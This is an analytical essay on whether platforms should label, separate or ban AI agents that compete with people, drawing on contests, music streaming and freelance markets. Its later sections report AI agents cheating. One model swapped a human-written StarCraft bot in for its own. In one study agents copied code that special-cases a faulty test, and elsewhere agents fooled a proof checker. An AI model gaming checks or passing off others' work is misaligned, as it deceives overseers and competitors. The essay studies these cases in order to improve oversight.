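Sites that host videos, pictures or music can require creators to disclose AI use or rely on a detector alone. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models this choice as a game between a platform, its creators and their viewers. The platform first decides whether to require disclosure and, if so, sets a penalty for hiding AI use. Each creator then works by hand, uses AI openly or uses AI secretly. Finally, viewers respond to the content and any label, and the platform takes a share of the revenue.

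Under mandatory disclosure, a creator's expected profit is

- by hand: (1 − r) − c
- with disclosed AI: (1 − r)fv − δc
- with hidden AI: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc.

Human-made content brings in revenue of 1 and costs c to make. AI content is worth v and costs a fraction δ as much. The platform's commission is r. If viewers know that AI made something, they value it at a fraction f of its worth, and f varies from 0 to 1 between creators because some audiences mind more than others. The detector is right with probability β. When it catches a creator hiding AI use, viewers' distrust further reduces the value by a factor k, and the platform imposes a penalty p.

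Suppose a video brings in $100 whether a person or an AI makes it, but costs $50 to make by hand and $10 with AI. The platform takes 30% of revenue, the detector is right 60% of the time, k is 0.8, and this creator's audience values AI work half as much when it is labelled. The creator earns $70 − $50 = $20 by working by hand and 0.7 × $50 − $10 = $25 by using AI and disclosing it. Hidden AI work brings in 0.8 × $50 = $40 if the detector catches it and $100 if not, an average of $64. With no penalty, the creator therefore earns 0.7 × $64 − $10 = $34.80 by hiding it. A $30 penalty when the detector catches the creator, deducted from revenue before the platform takes its share, lowers this to $22.20, so the creator earns more by disclosing.

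If creators' audiences are spread evenly between total rejection of AI and complete acceptance, Wu and colleagues' formulas imply that requiring disclosure with this penalty raises the platform's average income per video from about $21.80 to $25.10. Creators' average profit, however, falls from about $39 to $31. The share of creators who use AI falls from 95% to 57%, and all who still use it disclose it. If AI videos were instead worth $160 each, the platform would earn about $33.60 per video without a disclosure rule and $31.40 with one.

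The main result is that mandatory disclosure is best for the platform only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. As AI improves, the most profitable penalty for nondisclosure falls from one that stops all hiding to one that stops some of it, and eventually to zero. Creators as a group are always worse off under mandatory disclosure.

The model is a poor guide to contests because it assumes the platform cares only about revenue. AtCoder wants to measure people, so better AI gives it more reason to enforce its rules, not less. Wu and colleagues also assume that anyone wrongly flagged can clear their name through a free appeal. A detector that is right 60% of the time would wrongly flag 3,920 of the 9,800 honest entrants in the earlier contest, and hearing that many appeals would be expensive.

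### Deezer labels the music itself

Since the beginning of 2025, the French music-streaming service Deezer has run its own AI detector on the tracks it receives instead of waiting for musicians to disclose AI use. In June 2025 it began to label tracks made entirely by AI. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that nearly 90,000 such tracks now arrive every day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Deezer detected over 42 million of them between January 2025 and August 2026.

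Deezer leaves tracks it labels as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and plans to let users remove them from search results before the end of 2026. These tracks account for only 1–3% of listening, and in 2025 up to 85% of that listening was fraudulent, such as fake plays used to collect royalties. Deezer doesn't pay for fraudulent plays. In July it also began deleting AI tracks that people had promoted with fake plays or that nobody had played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

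Deezer can do this because its stated error rates are very low. Deezer (2026) estimates that the detector misses two in 1,000 AI tracks, and Deezer's *Detect AI music* gives a false-positive rate below 0.01%. On a day with 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human ones, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly label at most nine human tracks. A test this accurate would also solve most of the contest's problem, since it would catch nearly all of the 200 AI users and wrongly flag about one person.

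A contest organiser probably can't get such a test. A song gives a detector minutes of audio to analyse, and many AI tracks come from a few popular generators, such as Suno and Udio, whose output Deezer can study. A short program or a list of chess moves contains much less information. Even with music, the rates may not hold for new generators or altered recordings. *Detecting music deepfakes is easy but actually hard* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2024) reports 99.8% accuracy for an early detector but warns that such results aren't enough to show that a detector is robust. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in reporting favourable figures. Losing recommendations could seriously harm a musician whose song the detector mislabels.

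Listeners probably couldn't identify AI-made music themselves. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. Deezer (2026) reports that 74% of streaming users in this year's survey thought their playlists contained no fully AI-made music. Yet nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October already had at least one such track.

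In the same survey, 80% of people also wanted labels on AI-assisted music. Deezer's label covers only tracks made entirely by AI. To label AI-assisted tracks, Deezer would need to know whether a singer had used AI to write the lyrics or suggest a chord, and a finished recording may contain no trace of either.

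## Whether it is unfair to make people compete with AI agents

Even if a platform could identify every AI agent, it would still have to decide whether people have a right not to compete with them. Losing to a stronger competitor isn't unfair in itself. An amateur who meets a grandmaster in an open chess tournament will probably lose, but has no grounds for complaint against the organiser. Anyone who thinks it unfair to lose to an AI agent therefore needs another reason, which may apply in a programming contest but not in a market for logos.

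### Contests that measure human skill

Suppose a contest exists to rank people by how well they program. An AI agent's solutions don't show how well its operator programs, so a ranking that includes them no longer measures that skill. This argument holds only if the contest is meant to measure a particular human skill and the agent's work doesn't show that skill.

The philosopher Bernard Suits explained why it can matter how someone reaches a goal. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020). A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but nobody needs the ball to be there. Similarly, the organisers of a hacking contest hide the flags themselves, so they gain nothing when an agent finds them faster than a person would.

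But the rules settle which obstacles a game has, so people who agree to compete with AI are playing a different game. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that players in hacking contests disagree about AI because they are playing different games. Some compete to get the flag by the fastest means and others to become good at finding it, yet both appear on one scoreboard. DiceCTF, a leading contest, had no AI policy in 2026, and in practice a team needed AI to compete seriously.

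An organiser can sometimes fill a gap in the rules by asking what the game is for. In an 1887 baseball game, a player who had just scored blocked the catcher so that a teammate could score too. The rules forbade only runners from doing this, and he was no longer a runner. The umpire still called the teammate out, because baseball isn't meant to test wrestling ability. An organiser whose rules don't mention AI could reason the same way, but only if entrants could have worked out that the contest was for unaided people. After a season like DiceCTF's, many entrants would reasonably assume that AI was allowed.

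The other premise is harder to defend when operators are skilled too, since building or directing a good agent takes ability. Chess provides some evidence on whether this is the same ability people use when they compete unaided. Since 1998, some tournaments have let players consult an engine during the game. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared how the same 112 people did in ordinary tournaments, in these assisted ones, and in tournaments where they chose and set up an engine that played alone. In ordinary games, a player whose rating was 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. With engines, that advantage largely disappeared. Skill at working with engines affected results, and it was unrelated or even negatively related to skill at ordinary chess.

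The data end in 2017, and the estimate for engines that played alone rests on only 122 games. Still, the data are a good reason to keep separate ratings, because the best players with engines are largely different people from the best players without them. They are less useful for deciding whether to let AI into an ordinary contest, because everyone in an assisted chess tournament has agreed to the format and may use an engine, whereas in an open contest some people have AI and others don't.

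Chess also differs from many contests in that near-perfect play usually ends in a draw. In Krakowski and colleagues' data, draws rose from 39% of ordinary games to 54% of assisted games and 77% of engine games. In correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and may use engines, 87% of games in one world championship final were draws, according to The Washington Times (2016). The champion won four games and drew 12. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, when players relied mainly on printed material, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In November 2025, readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* discussed a new scoring system that splits a drawn game 3–1 if one side has more material. One objected that engines already have their own championship and that nobody should change chess to suit them. A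 heuristic programming contest doesn't have this problem, because AI users can keep outscoring each other.

A team whose AI does 90% of the work makes a ranking much less fair if some teams compete without AI, but only slightly less fair if every team uses it. At Insomni'hack, another hacking contest, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges using AI. Of the other three, one involved a game on a physical console, one required persuading the organisers in person, and one was too large for the AI tools. Suppose the AI did all the work on the 27. If every rival's AI could solve the same 27, the ranking would depend entirely on how people did on the other three. But a team without AI that solved those three and 20 others by hand would score 23, and would lose to a team whose members had solved none themselves.

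### The comparison with doping

Defenders of drug bans in sport argue that drugs undermine the display of excellence, give users an unfair advantage and damage athletes' health. Opponents of the bans reply that drugs are no different from cushioned running shoes or laser eye surgery, which sports allow.

Entering an autonomous AI agent is in one way worse than doping, because a doped runner still has to run, while the person who enters an agent may have nothing to do during the contest. Riding a bicycle in a marathon is a closer comparison. But a drug ban protects athletes who would otherwise have to risk their health to keep up, whereas people who use AI to keep up mainly risk their money and their own development. One player in hacking contests told Macaulay and colleagues that he had meant to learn cryptography, but found that AI could do it all and no longer felt the need.

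Some philosophers object to doping but still oppose banning it, because enforcement costs too much and intrudes on athletes' rights. The same argument applies quite well to AI: an organiser should probably not ban it if the only way to enforce the ban is to film entrants in their bedrooms. RitzSec, an online hacking contest that forbade solving challenges entirely with AI, found a less intrusive method and banned about 100 teams. It required written explanations from teams in line for prizes, interviewed the top teams and looked for invented flags (the codes that prove a challenge was solved), which people almost never submit. It used suspicious timing only to decide what to investigate.

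### What people should know before they enter

People who enter a competition put in time, money or rating points. Their agreement to compete counts for less if someone withheld a fact that would have changed their minds, as the presence of AI agents would for many people. Some philosophers of sport similarly hold that a contest's rules get their authority from the competitors' agreement to follow them.

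Organisers only have to tell competitors facts that matter to the purpose of the competition. A player who refuses to face foreigners has no right to a list of opponents' nationalities, even though it might change their mind about playing. The use of AI usually does matter, because it affects both the chance of winning and what a win shows.

A more awkward objection is that the plain label "an AI" had no detectable effect on how people bid in Ferraz and Houf's auction. But their participants couldn't decline to play, so the auction didn't test whether the label affects the decision that matters here, which is whether to compete at all.

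The consent argument supports telling people that they may face AI agents, but little more. Someone who knows that a chess site has bots, and can choose to play only people, has no complaint about consent. But a freelancer who depends on one site for a living can't realistically leave, so even after being told about the agents, they don't compete with them voluntarily.

Having to play against an AI isn't unfair in itself. Suppose a labelled chess bot plays like a beginner and only in unrated games. It takes nobody's prize, points or place, and some people will enjoy practising against it, so fairness to other players gives the site no reason to exclude it. If the site hides the label, though, even people who win have a complaint, because they think they have beaten a person. Marvel Rivals players may have this complaint, since some of their easy wins may be against hidden bots.

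### Paying for a stronger agent

The result of a competition should depend on what the competition is meant to reward. That is rarely spending on AI, yet competitors who spend more can get a better model, more attempts or more agents. AtCoder has worried about costly AI plans for this reason. Macaulay and colleagues report that one team is said to have spent about $8,000 on AI at a European hacking contest in October 2025.

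Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much a better agent was worth in a market where 69 employees had AI agents trade their belongings. In some rounds, people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 in one round, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with Opus did, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

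Long before AI, people could buy advantages such as coaching, free time and faster computers. Sport often responds by standardising equipment. Loland points out in *Caster Semenya, athlete classification, and fair equality of opportunity in sport* that nobody could judge sailors' skill if their boats were too different. AtCoder's idea of giving everyone the same AI credit follows this logic.

Giving everyone the same AI makes a good contest between people only if the task leaves them something to do. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once the researchers had accounted for what sellers wanted for their goods. If everyone had used the same model, their instructions might have affected the results very little. At ISUCON, however, teams with similar tools got very different scores.

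### The comparison with weight classes

Platforms could instead match competitors by strength, as some sports do with weight classes. Loland justifies these classes by distinguishing inequalities that athletes can't do much about, such as body size, age and sex, from those they can change by training. Sport has a reason to create classes when the first kind has a large and systematic effect on results. By this test, people and AI agents belong in different classes, because training won't let a person try thousands of solutions in an afternoon. It is less clear that people who use AI and people who don't belong in different classes, because a competitor without AI can often get it by subscribing to a service.

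An agent's strength is harder to measure than a boxer's weight because it may change with every update or increase in budget. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) suggests that users could tell their agents to deal only with equally capable agents. For this to work, someone would have to keep testing the agents.

Binney, in *Fair Equality of Opportunity, Luck Egalitarianism and Categories in Sport*, rejects Loland's justification of the standard categories in sport but thinks its principles matter for certain handicap sports, which group people by performance or potential. Game sites already do something similar when they match a bot rated 1,200 with people rated 1,200. Paralympic sport avoids performance classes because they would move athletes up for training well, but AI agents don't need that protection. Matching by rating still leaves differences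 between people and bots in speed, stamina and typical mistakes. Canaan and Togelius (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, concluded that no way of comparing people and AI at a game is completely fair.

Concern about unequal wealth can also be a reason to allow AI agents. Suppose a small trader with a $20 agent bargains with a company that employs professional buyers. If agents were banned, the company would still have its buyers, but the trader would have no help. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that unequal access to agents could add to the advantages of the rich, but that cheap, capable agents could also do work that used to require expensive experts.

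If the company then buys a stronger agent, the trader may be no better off than before. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether this is so, because everyone in it bargained through an agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions one remedy, a baseline service, which would presumably give everyone a decent agent. That would help the trader more than a ban would. But in a contest meant to measure unaided skill, a poor entrant's cheap agent distorts the result as much as a rich entrant's expensive one. Organisers of such contests can instead help poor entrants by waiving fees or paying for travel.

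### What a buyer is owed

Someone who pays for a result wants the best one for the money, and often its value doesn't depend on who produced it. In those cases, keeping AI agents out makes the buyer worse off to protect people who offer less. HackerOne pays the same for AI findings as for human ones for much the same reason. A bug hunter who loses a bounty to a faster agent may be badly hurt by the loss, but has no stronger claim to the money than if a faster person had won.

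Some buyers want human work, though, like the client with the wedding speech, and a buyer who has to read 200 proposals has reason to limit entry. Some competitions, such as rated chess games, have no buyer.

Even where the argument holds, it doesn't give anyone a right to hide AI. A buyer who cares only about quality can ignore a label. Some buyers might reject better work out of prejudice, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's market for games, buyers who saw the labels still preferred the AI's games.

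### Sending an agent as a representative

People may send a lawyer to negotiate or a broker to buy shares, and the other side has no right to insist that they come in person. People should arguably be just as free to send an AI agent that does the same job. Kapoor and colleagues defend such agents, but they distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one side, from go-betweens, such as matchmakers, who deal with both. They want agents that act only for their users, but expect the big platforms to supply agents that serve the platforms. The comparison with a lawyer is weak for a shopping agent that steers its user towards sellers who paid for this.

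A client can also take a disloyal lawyer to court or to a professional body. Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody has found a way to make an agent reliably loyal. Their case for delegation includes a form of disclosure, because they propose agent credentials, though these would probably not show everyone who is responsible for an agent.

A lawyer can handle only so many clients, while one operator can run hundreds of agents. A platform can therefore let people send a representative without letting them enter a ticket draw 100 times.

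People also can't delegate everything. A student may hire a tutor but may not send the tutor to sit the exam. The same goes for a survey or a rated chess game, where the point is that a particular person answers or plays. When someone orders a toothbrush, it hardly matters who clicks the button, so the case for delegation is much stronger. Kapoor and colleagues think competition regulators could even forbid platforms to block users' agents, which would rule out a ban like eBay's.

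### People who rely on AI

Bans and labels can be hardest on people who need AI to take part. The evidence from hacking contests is mostly about beginners. Macaulay and colleagues describe an occasional player who met a task that accepted only printable characters. An AI assistant named the relevant technique without producing the flag, and the player could carry on. But AI doesn't always help beginners this way. At an event for younger entrants, the organisers supplied a limited model that could explain concepts but not solve challenges. Many teams tried to solve challenges with it anyway, failed and lost interest.

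For a disabled competitor, the main question is whether AI replaces the ability the competition is about. Suppose a freelance designer can't type for long. Her agent finds jobs, turns her dictated notes into proposals and sends the files, but she draws every logo herself. Her clients are paying for logos, so banning the agent would shut out a good designer without protecting them.

A label that said only "AI" could also make her lose work. Clients might think AI had drawn the logos, and she might have to tell strangers about her disability to correct them. The label "Proposal written with AI" would be more accurate and do less harm. If the agent also drew the logos, her clients would have the same interest in knowing as any other designer's clients.

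Contests can use the same test. An entrant who uses software to take dictation or read a problem aloud still has to solve the problem. A cryptography player of national-team standard made a similar distinction, telling Macaulay and colleagues that agents ruin a competition but that using AI to look up information or explain a concept only speeds up background work.

An organiser could allow helpful tools only to people who prove a disability, but those people would have to hand over medical details. It is simpler to let everyone use tools that don't do the tested work. AtCoder does this with translation, so nobody has to prove that they can't read Japanese. Allowing such tools doesn't help people whose disability affects the tested ability. They may need a class of their own, as in Paralympic sport.

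### Why a label needs less justification than a ban

A platform should have better reasons for a policy that restricts AI agents and their operators more. A label usually takes away only the operator's secrecy. The agent can still compete, and other people decide what to make of the information. Separation denies the agent some opponents and perhaps the main prize, while exclusion keeps it out of the competition entirely. To require a label, a platform needs to show only that opponents, buyers or others affected could reasonably want to know. To separate agents, it should show that mixing them with people undermines the competition's purpose. To exclude them, it should also show that a separate division would fail or cost too much.

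The right way to treat an agent that finds security flaws could therefore depend on where it competes. A company that wants its flaws fixed has reason to accept the agent's reports on the same terms as people's. The organiser of a practice event may need only to label the agent as AI. The organisers of a contest that picks a national team have reason to exclude the agent, and several national finals already ban AI and have staff walk the room to enforce the ban.

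Labels can be a significant burden. If Amazon's software blocks every agent that identifies itself, requiring agents to identify themselves amounts to banning them, and Amazon should have to justify it as a ban. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, players with an AI label earned about 18% less. A platform can reduce this burden by showing the label only to those who need it, as EU exchanges do with the codes that identify trading algorithms.

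Separation can also disadvantage people more than agents. KalmarCTF, a hacking contest, ran a second scoreboard for players who declared that they had used no AI, but offered no prizes on it. A player told Macaulay and colleagues that a human-only division at one event had drawn little interest because there was no reward for entering. Organisers who want people to compete without AI need to offer worthwhile rewards in that division.

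## Effects on human welfare and on the oversight of AI agents

A human-only scoreboard without prizes, like KalmarCTF's, adds nothing to people's income. Even a well-funded human division can restore only what people lose by sharing a match, a ranking or a prize with AI agents. If a client leaves a designer for an AI agent that makes logos for $20, the designer loses the sale whether the agent advertised on the same site or on one for agents only.

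### Income, prices and enjoyment

The table distinguishes the effects of AI competition under any rule from the effects of separating AI agents and people. The last column shows how much of this is based on measurement.

| Affected | AI competition under any rule | What separation changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's income | Routine work probably pays less | Reserves prizes for people, but can't keep buyers who prefer agents | Freelance bids fell slightly after ChatGPT, for uncertain reasons; the effect of separation is conjecture |
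| People's ratings | No direct loss if agents stay out of rated games | Stops people losing points to agents | Arithmetic of rating systems |
| Buyers | More choice, sometimes better work | Helps those who want human work to find it | Buyers in an experiment offered more for AI-designed games; nobody seems to have tested separate shops |
| Investors on an exchange | Depends on how well informed the agents are | Those who stay pay more when uninformed traders leave | Theoretical model |
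| Enjoyment | Some people lose interest in a skill that machines do better | Gives people human opponents, if enough of them join | Users' complaints and laboratory studies, which disagree |

Protecting people's income in a market usually leaves buyers worse off in some way. Suppose 100 clients each want a logo, and people charge $100 while agents charge $20. Thirty clients insist on human work and the rest don't care who makes their logo. If the site puts agents in their own section, people sell 30 logos for a total of $3,000, because the other 70 clients go to the agents.

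Now suppose the site bans agents and the clients have nowhere else to go. Forty of the 70 pay a human designer $100, and the other 30 go without a logo. The designers' sales rise by $4,000, but they have to draw 40 more logos to earn it. The 40 clients who switch pay $80 more each, or $3,200 in total. If a logo was worth an average of $60 to the 30 who go without, they lose an average of $40 each, or $1,200 in total. Clients therefore lose $4,400, slightly more than the designers take in. The ban would compare better if fewer clients went without.

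Nobody buys the programs written in a programming contest, so a separate prize fund can move money from agents' operators to people without this drawback. Sponsors might pay more or less for a human-only event, but there is very little evidence either way.

Bargaining agents could also destroy value whatever rule platforms adopt. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people often gain by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and that an AI agent's preferences are easy to set this way. Suppose a sofa is worth $60 to its owner and $100 to a buyer, so a sale creates $40 of value. If both sides tell their agents to hold out for at least $30 of that $40, there is no sale and the value is lost. Labels wouldn't solve this, since the sale could fail even if each side knew that the other's AI agent would hold out.

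Evidence on how AI affects people's enjoyment of contests is conflicting. AtCoder reported in 2024 that its users were enjoying contests much less because of AI, while Zhou and colleagues' review found that people in contests were more satisfied with artificial opponents than with human ones. The difference may be because the review's laboratory participants had no long-standing rating or community to lose.

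People still play millions of games a day on Chess.com, long after machines surpassed them at chess, which suggests that people can keep enjoying a game that machines play better. Separating AI agents from people probably helps, because players on the site can expect a human opponent, but chess has also benefited from popular streamers and cheap phones. A game with few players might not have enough people to fill a human-only division at quiet times.

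### First jobs

Agents are well suited to the small, routine jobs that beginners often do first. Those jobs can be worth much more to beginners than the pay, because they can lead to more work. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), the economist Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen applicants for short data-entry jobs on oDesk, a site that later became part of Upwork, and rated their work publicly. These workers later found considerably more work than the applicants she hadn't hired.

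A client has little reason to consider how losing a job to an agent affects a newcomer's later earnings. Suppose a newcomer would do a job for $30 and earn an extra $200 later because of the good rating. If an agent does the job for $5, the client saves $25 and the newcomer misses out on $230, less the value of the time the work would have taken. Labelling the agent wouldn't change the client's choice. Reserving some small jobs for new members could, although someone would have to cover the difference in price.

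Pallais measured the value of a first job before AI agents existed. For freelance sites, we can still only guess whether agents now prevent many people from getting started, and whether those people find another way to start.

Beginners also learn by entering contests. In the Australian game-making challenge that closed, judges couldn't tell what students had made themselves. A separate AI division doesn't solve this problem, because judges would need the same information to decide which entries belong in it.

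### Learning from stronger programs

The best evidence that people can learn from stronger machines comes from Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. A smaller loss relative to the program's choice means a better decision. If the program's move would have given a 55% chance and the player's move gave 52%, the player lost three percentage points.

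The quality of Go players' decisions stayed much the same for 66 years, according to Scientific American, and began to improve after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also started to try moves that nobody had played before, and to try them earlier in the game. New moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but Shin and colleagues found that they became associated with better decisions afterwards.

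The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so Shin and colleagues write only that AI "may have" caused the improvement. The sudden change after 66 years of little change makes coincidence less likely. The study also used an AI to judge the moves, so a player who memorised an AI's openings would score well without necessarily understanding them.

Later work gives some idea of how much of the improvement comes from memorisation. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined 749,190 moves by professional Go players before and after the public release of a strong Go program. The improvement was largest early in the game, where memorised openings help most. But players also made fewer and smaller mistakes, and young players improved more than older ones.

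Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions. All four then did better on new positions that used the same ideas. With four players and no comparison group, the study shows that such teaching is possible but gives little evidence of how well it works.

Professional Go tournaments remained contests between people throughout this period, but players could study a program's games at home and use it to check their own. Keeping programs out of human competition therefore doesn't prevent people from learning from them, as long as people can use them elsewhere. Playing against a program in a ranked game may add some useful pressure, but these studies don't measure that.

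### Lost motivation and skill

Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo beat in 2016, retired three years later and described AI as "an entity that cannot be defeated". But he is one player, and many of his rivals kept playing. The hacking-contest player who gave up learning cryptography because AI could do it is also a single case, though a worrying one for contests meant to teach. Conlon and Schwardmann found a milder effect in an experiment, where designers who watched the AI make a game took slightly less pride in their own.

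Evidence on skill is stronger, but it concerns people who use AI for help rather than compete with it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave maths exercises to nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey and let some of them use GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the exercises than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam where no one had AI. A version designed to give hints largely avoided the harm.

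Experienced people may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before they began using AI regularly and in 22.4% afterwards. Patients or workloads may also have changed, so AI may not explain the whole drop.

Go professionals seem to have avoided this loss, possibly because they still have to play tournaments without AI. A human-only division gives programmers the same reason to practise unaided. This may be separation's greatest benefit for people who want to learn, but no one appears to have tested whether entrants to such divisions learn more.

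### Tracing harm to an operator

Labels and registers can also help people supervise the agents. Suppose a bug makes an agent send thousands of useless proposals from 50 accounts on a freelance site. If a register links the accounts to their operator, the site can suspend them together and contact the operator, instead of having to investigate each account. If the register also lists the model, the site can warn other operators who use it. Signed requests make it harder for someone else to pose as a registered agent.

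A label also lets investigators compare an agent's current behavior with its history. An agent that has always bid on ten jobs a day and suddenly bids on 5,000 stands out, even if each bid looks normal. Innocent updates can also cause sudden changes, so investigators can use the history to decide where to look, but it proves little by itself.

Critics reply that harmful operators won't register. Suppose ten of a site's 100 agents cause harm. If all 90 harmless agents register but only two of the harmful ones do, about 2% of registered agents cause harm, compared with 10% of all agents on the site. A regulator who relied on the register would badly underestimate how common harmful agents are.

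This is a good argument against using a register to measure how safe agents are. It is less persuasive as an argument against having a register, because operators with nothing to hide also have accidents, such as Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022.

A separate venue for agents makes it clear that every entrant is an agent, but may remove the people who would notice problems. Poker players have caught bots by pooling their records, but people who played Diplomacy against the AI agent Cicero didn't recognise it during their games. People in a mixed venue don't reliably notice problems, especially when nobody has told them which competitors to watch.

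### The StarCraft bot that GPT-6 Astra didn't write

A tournament in October 2026 shows the effects that labels and spectators can have. In StarSkirmish, language models each have one hour to write a program, or bot, that plays the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War against other models' bots and bots written by people. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) describes a field of 62 entrants, including 50 bots written by ten models and nine competitive bots written by people.

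On 2 October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was losing to human-written bots in a StarCraft tournament when it downloaded one of the best, Stardust, and ran it in place of its own bot. Bruce Nielsen had written Stardust in 2020. A spectator, Rod Breslau, posted about the switch during the matches. McPheeters, who runs the tournament, wrote that he was "rolling back GPT-6 Astra's code" so that it would not be contaminated, and let the model continue, according to Kotaku's *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (2026).

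McPheeters knew which model controlled the entry and had a copy of its earlier code, so he could undo the switch without stopping the tournament. An organiser who saw only an unlabelled account suddenly playing like Stardust would have had much more to investigate. It isn't clear who noticed the switch first, but the matches had an audience that knew the human-written bots. An agents-only tournament without spectators might have missed it, although software that compared entries with well-known bots could have caught it.

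The model's results varied widely after the rollback. A few hours later, McPheeters said it could beat top bots. Two days later, he asked whether it could avoid losing 1,000 games in a row and answered "no", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026).

The next version of the benchmark, published on 15 October, gave the models no internet access. GPT-6 Astra was still the best model but won only 7% of its games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots (McPheeters, 2026, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*). An entrant with a steady 7% chance per game would win five in a row less than twice in a million tries, so such a streak would be a good reason to inspect its code. It wouldn't prove cheating, because a model allowed to rewrite its bot may have found a real improvement.

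### How cheating spreads between agents

In the StarCraft tournament, one model violated the spirit of the contest on its own. Agents that can see each other's work may also learn cheating from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written to get past a particular test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent typically wrote code that recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass. In most team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected.

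| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences suggest that agents took acceptance as permission to cheat. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were told in a single sentence that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with four of 68 that didn't see the sentence. Rejecting cheats helped less than an organiser might hope, perhaps because the next agent could still learn from a rejected cheat how to do it.

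Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the cheat was already recorded as accepted. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if the planted honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. On the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the habit did not always last.

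About 80% of the agents used the same OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did. A platform therefore shouldn't assume one company's agents will stay honest in every setting.

A less controlled case supports the same conclusion. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs found a way to fool the automatic checker, and others found its fake proofs in a library that stored every accepted proof. Some agents reported the cheating but could not stop it, as Vaid notes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence so far that any agent in another swarm had tried to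 report the bad behaviour.

All these agents were teammates, and rivals might copy each other more or less than teammates do. No people took part in Vaid's experiments, so we can't tell from them whether a human competitor would have stopped the cheating. But programming contests often publish winning entries, which gives agents accepted work to imitate whether or not people also compete. Separation adds a risk if it leaves nobody with both a reason to object to a result and the power to reverse it. An organiser can reduce that risk by giving a person this power and checking entries before marking them as accepted.

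### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Agents can also harm people without breaking any rule they were given. Hadfield and Koh review research in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. In a well-known 2020 simulation by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, the algorithms never communicated, but over a very large number of rounds they learned to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own and then gradually return to high prices.

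For example, suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them €1.00, to a total of 100 customers a day. If both charge €1.30, they split the customers and each makes 50 × €0.30 = €15. If one cuts its price to €1.20, it wins all 100 customers and makes €20. If the other then cuts to €1.10 and the first matches it, each makes only €5 a day until prices recover. The first shop has gained €5 for one day and loses €10 on each day of the price war. An algorithm that learns from its profits can learn that cutting prices reduces profits overall, and customers keep paying €1.30.

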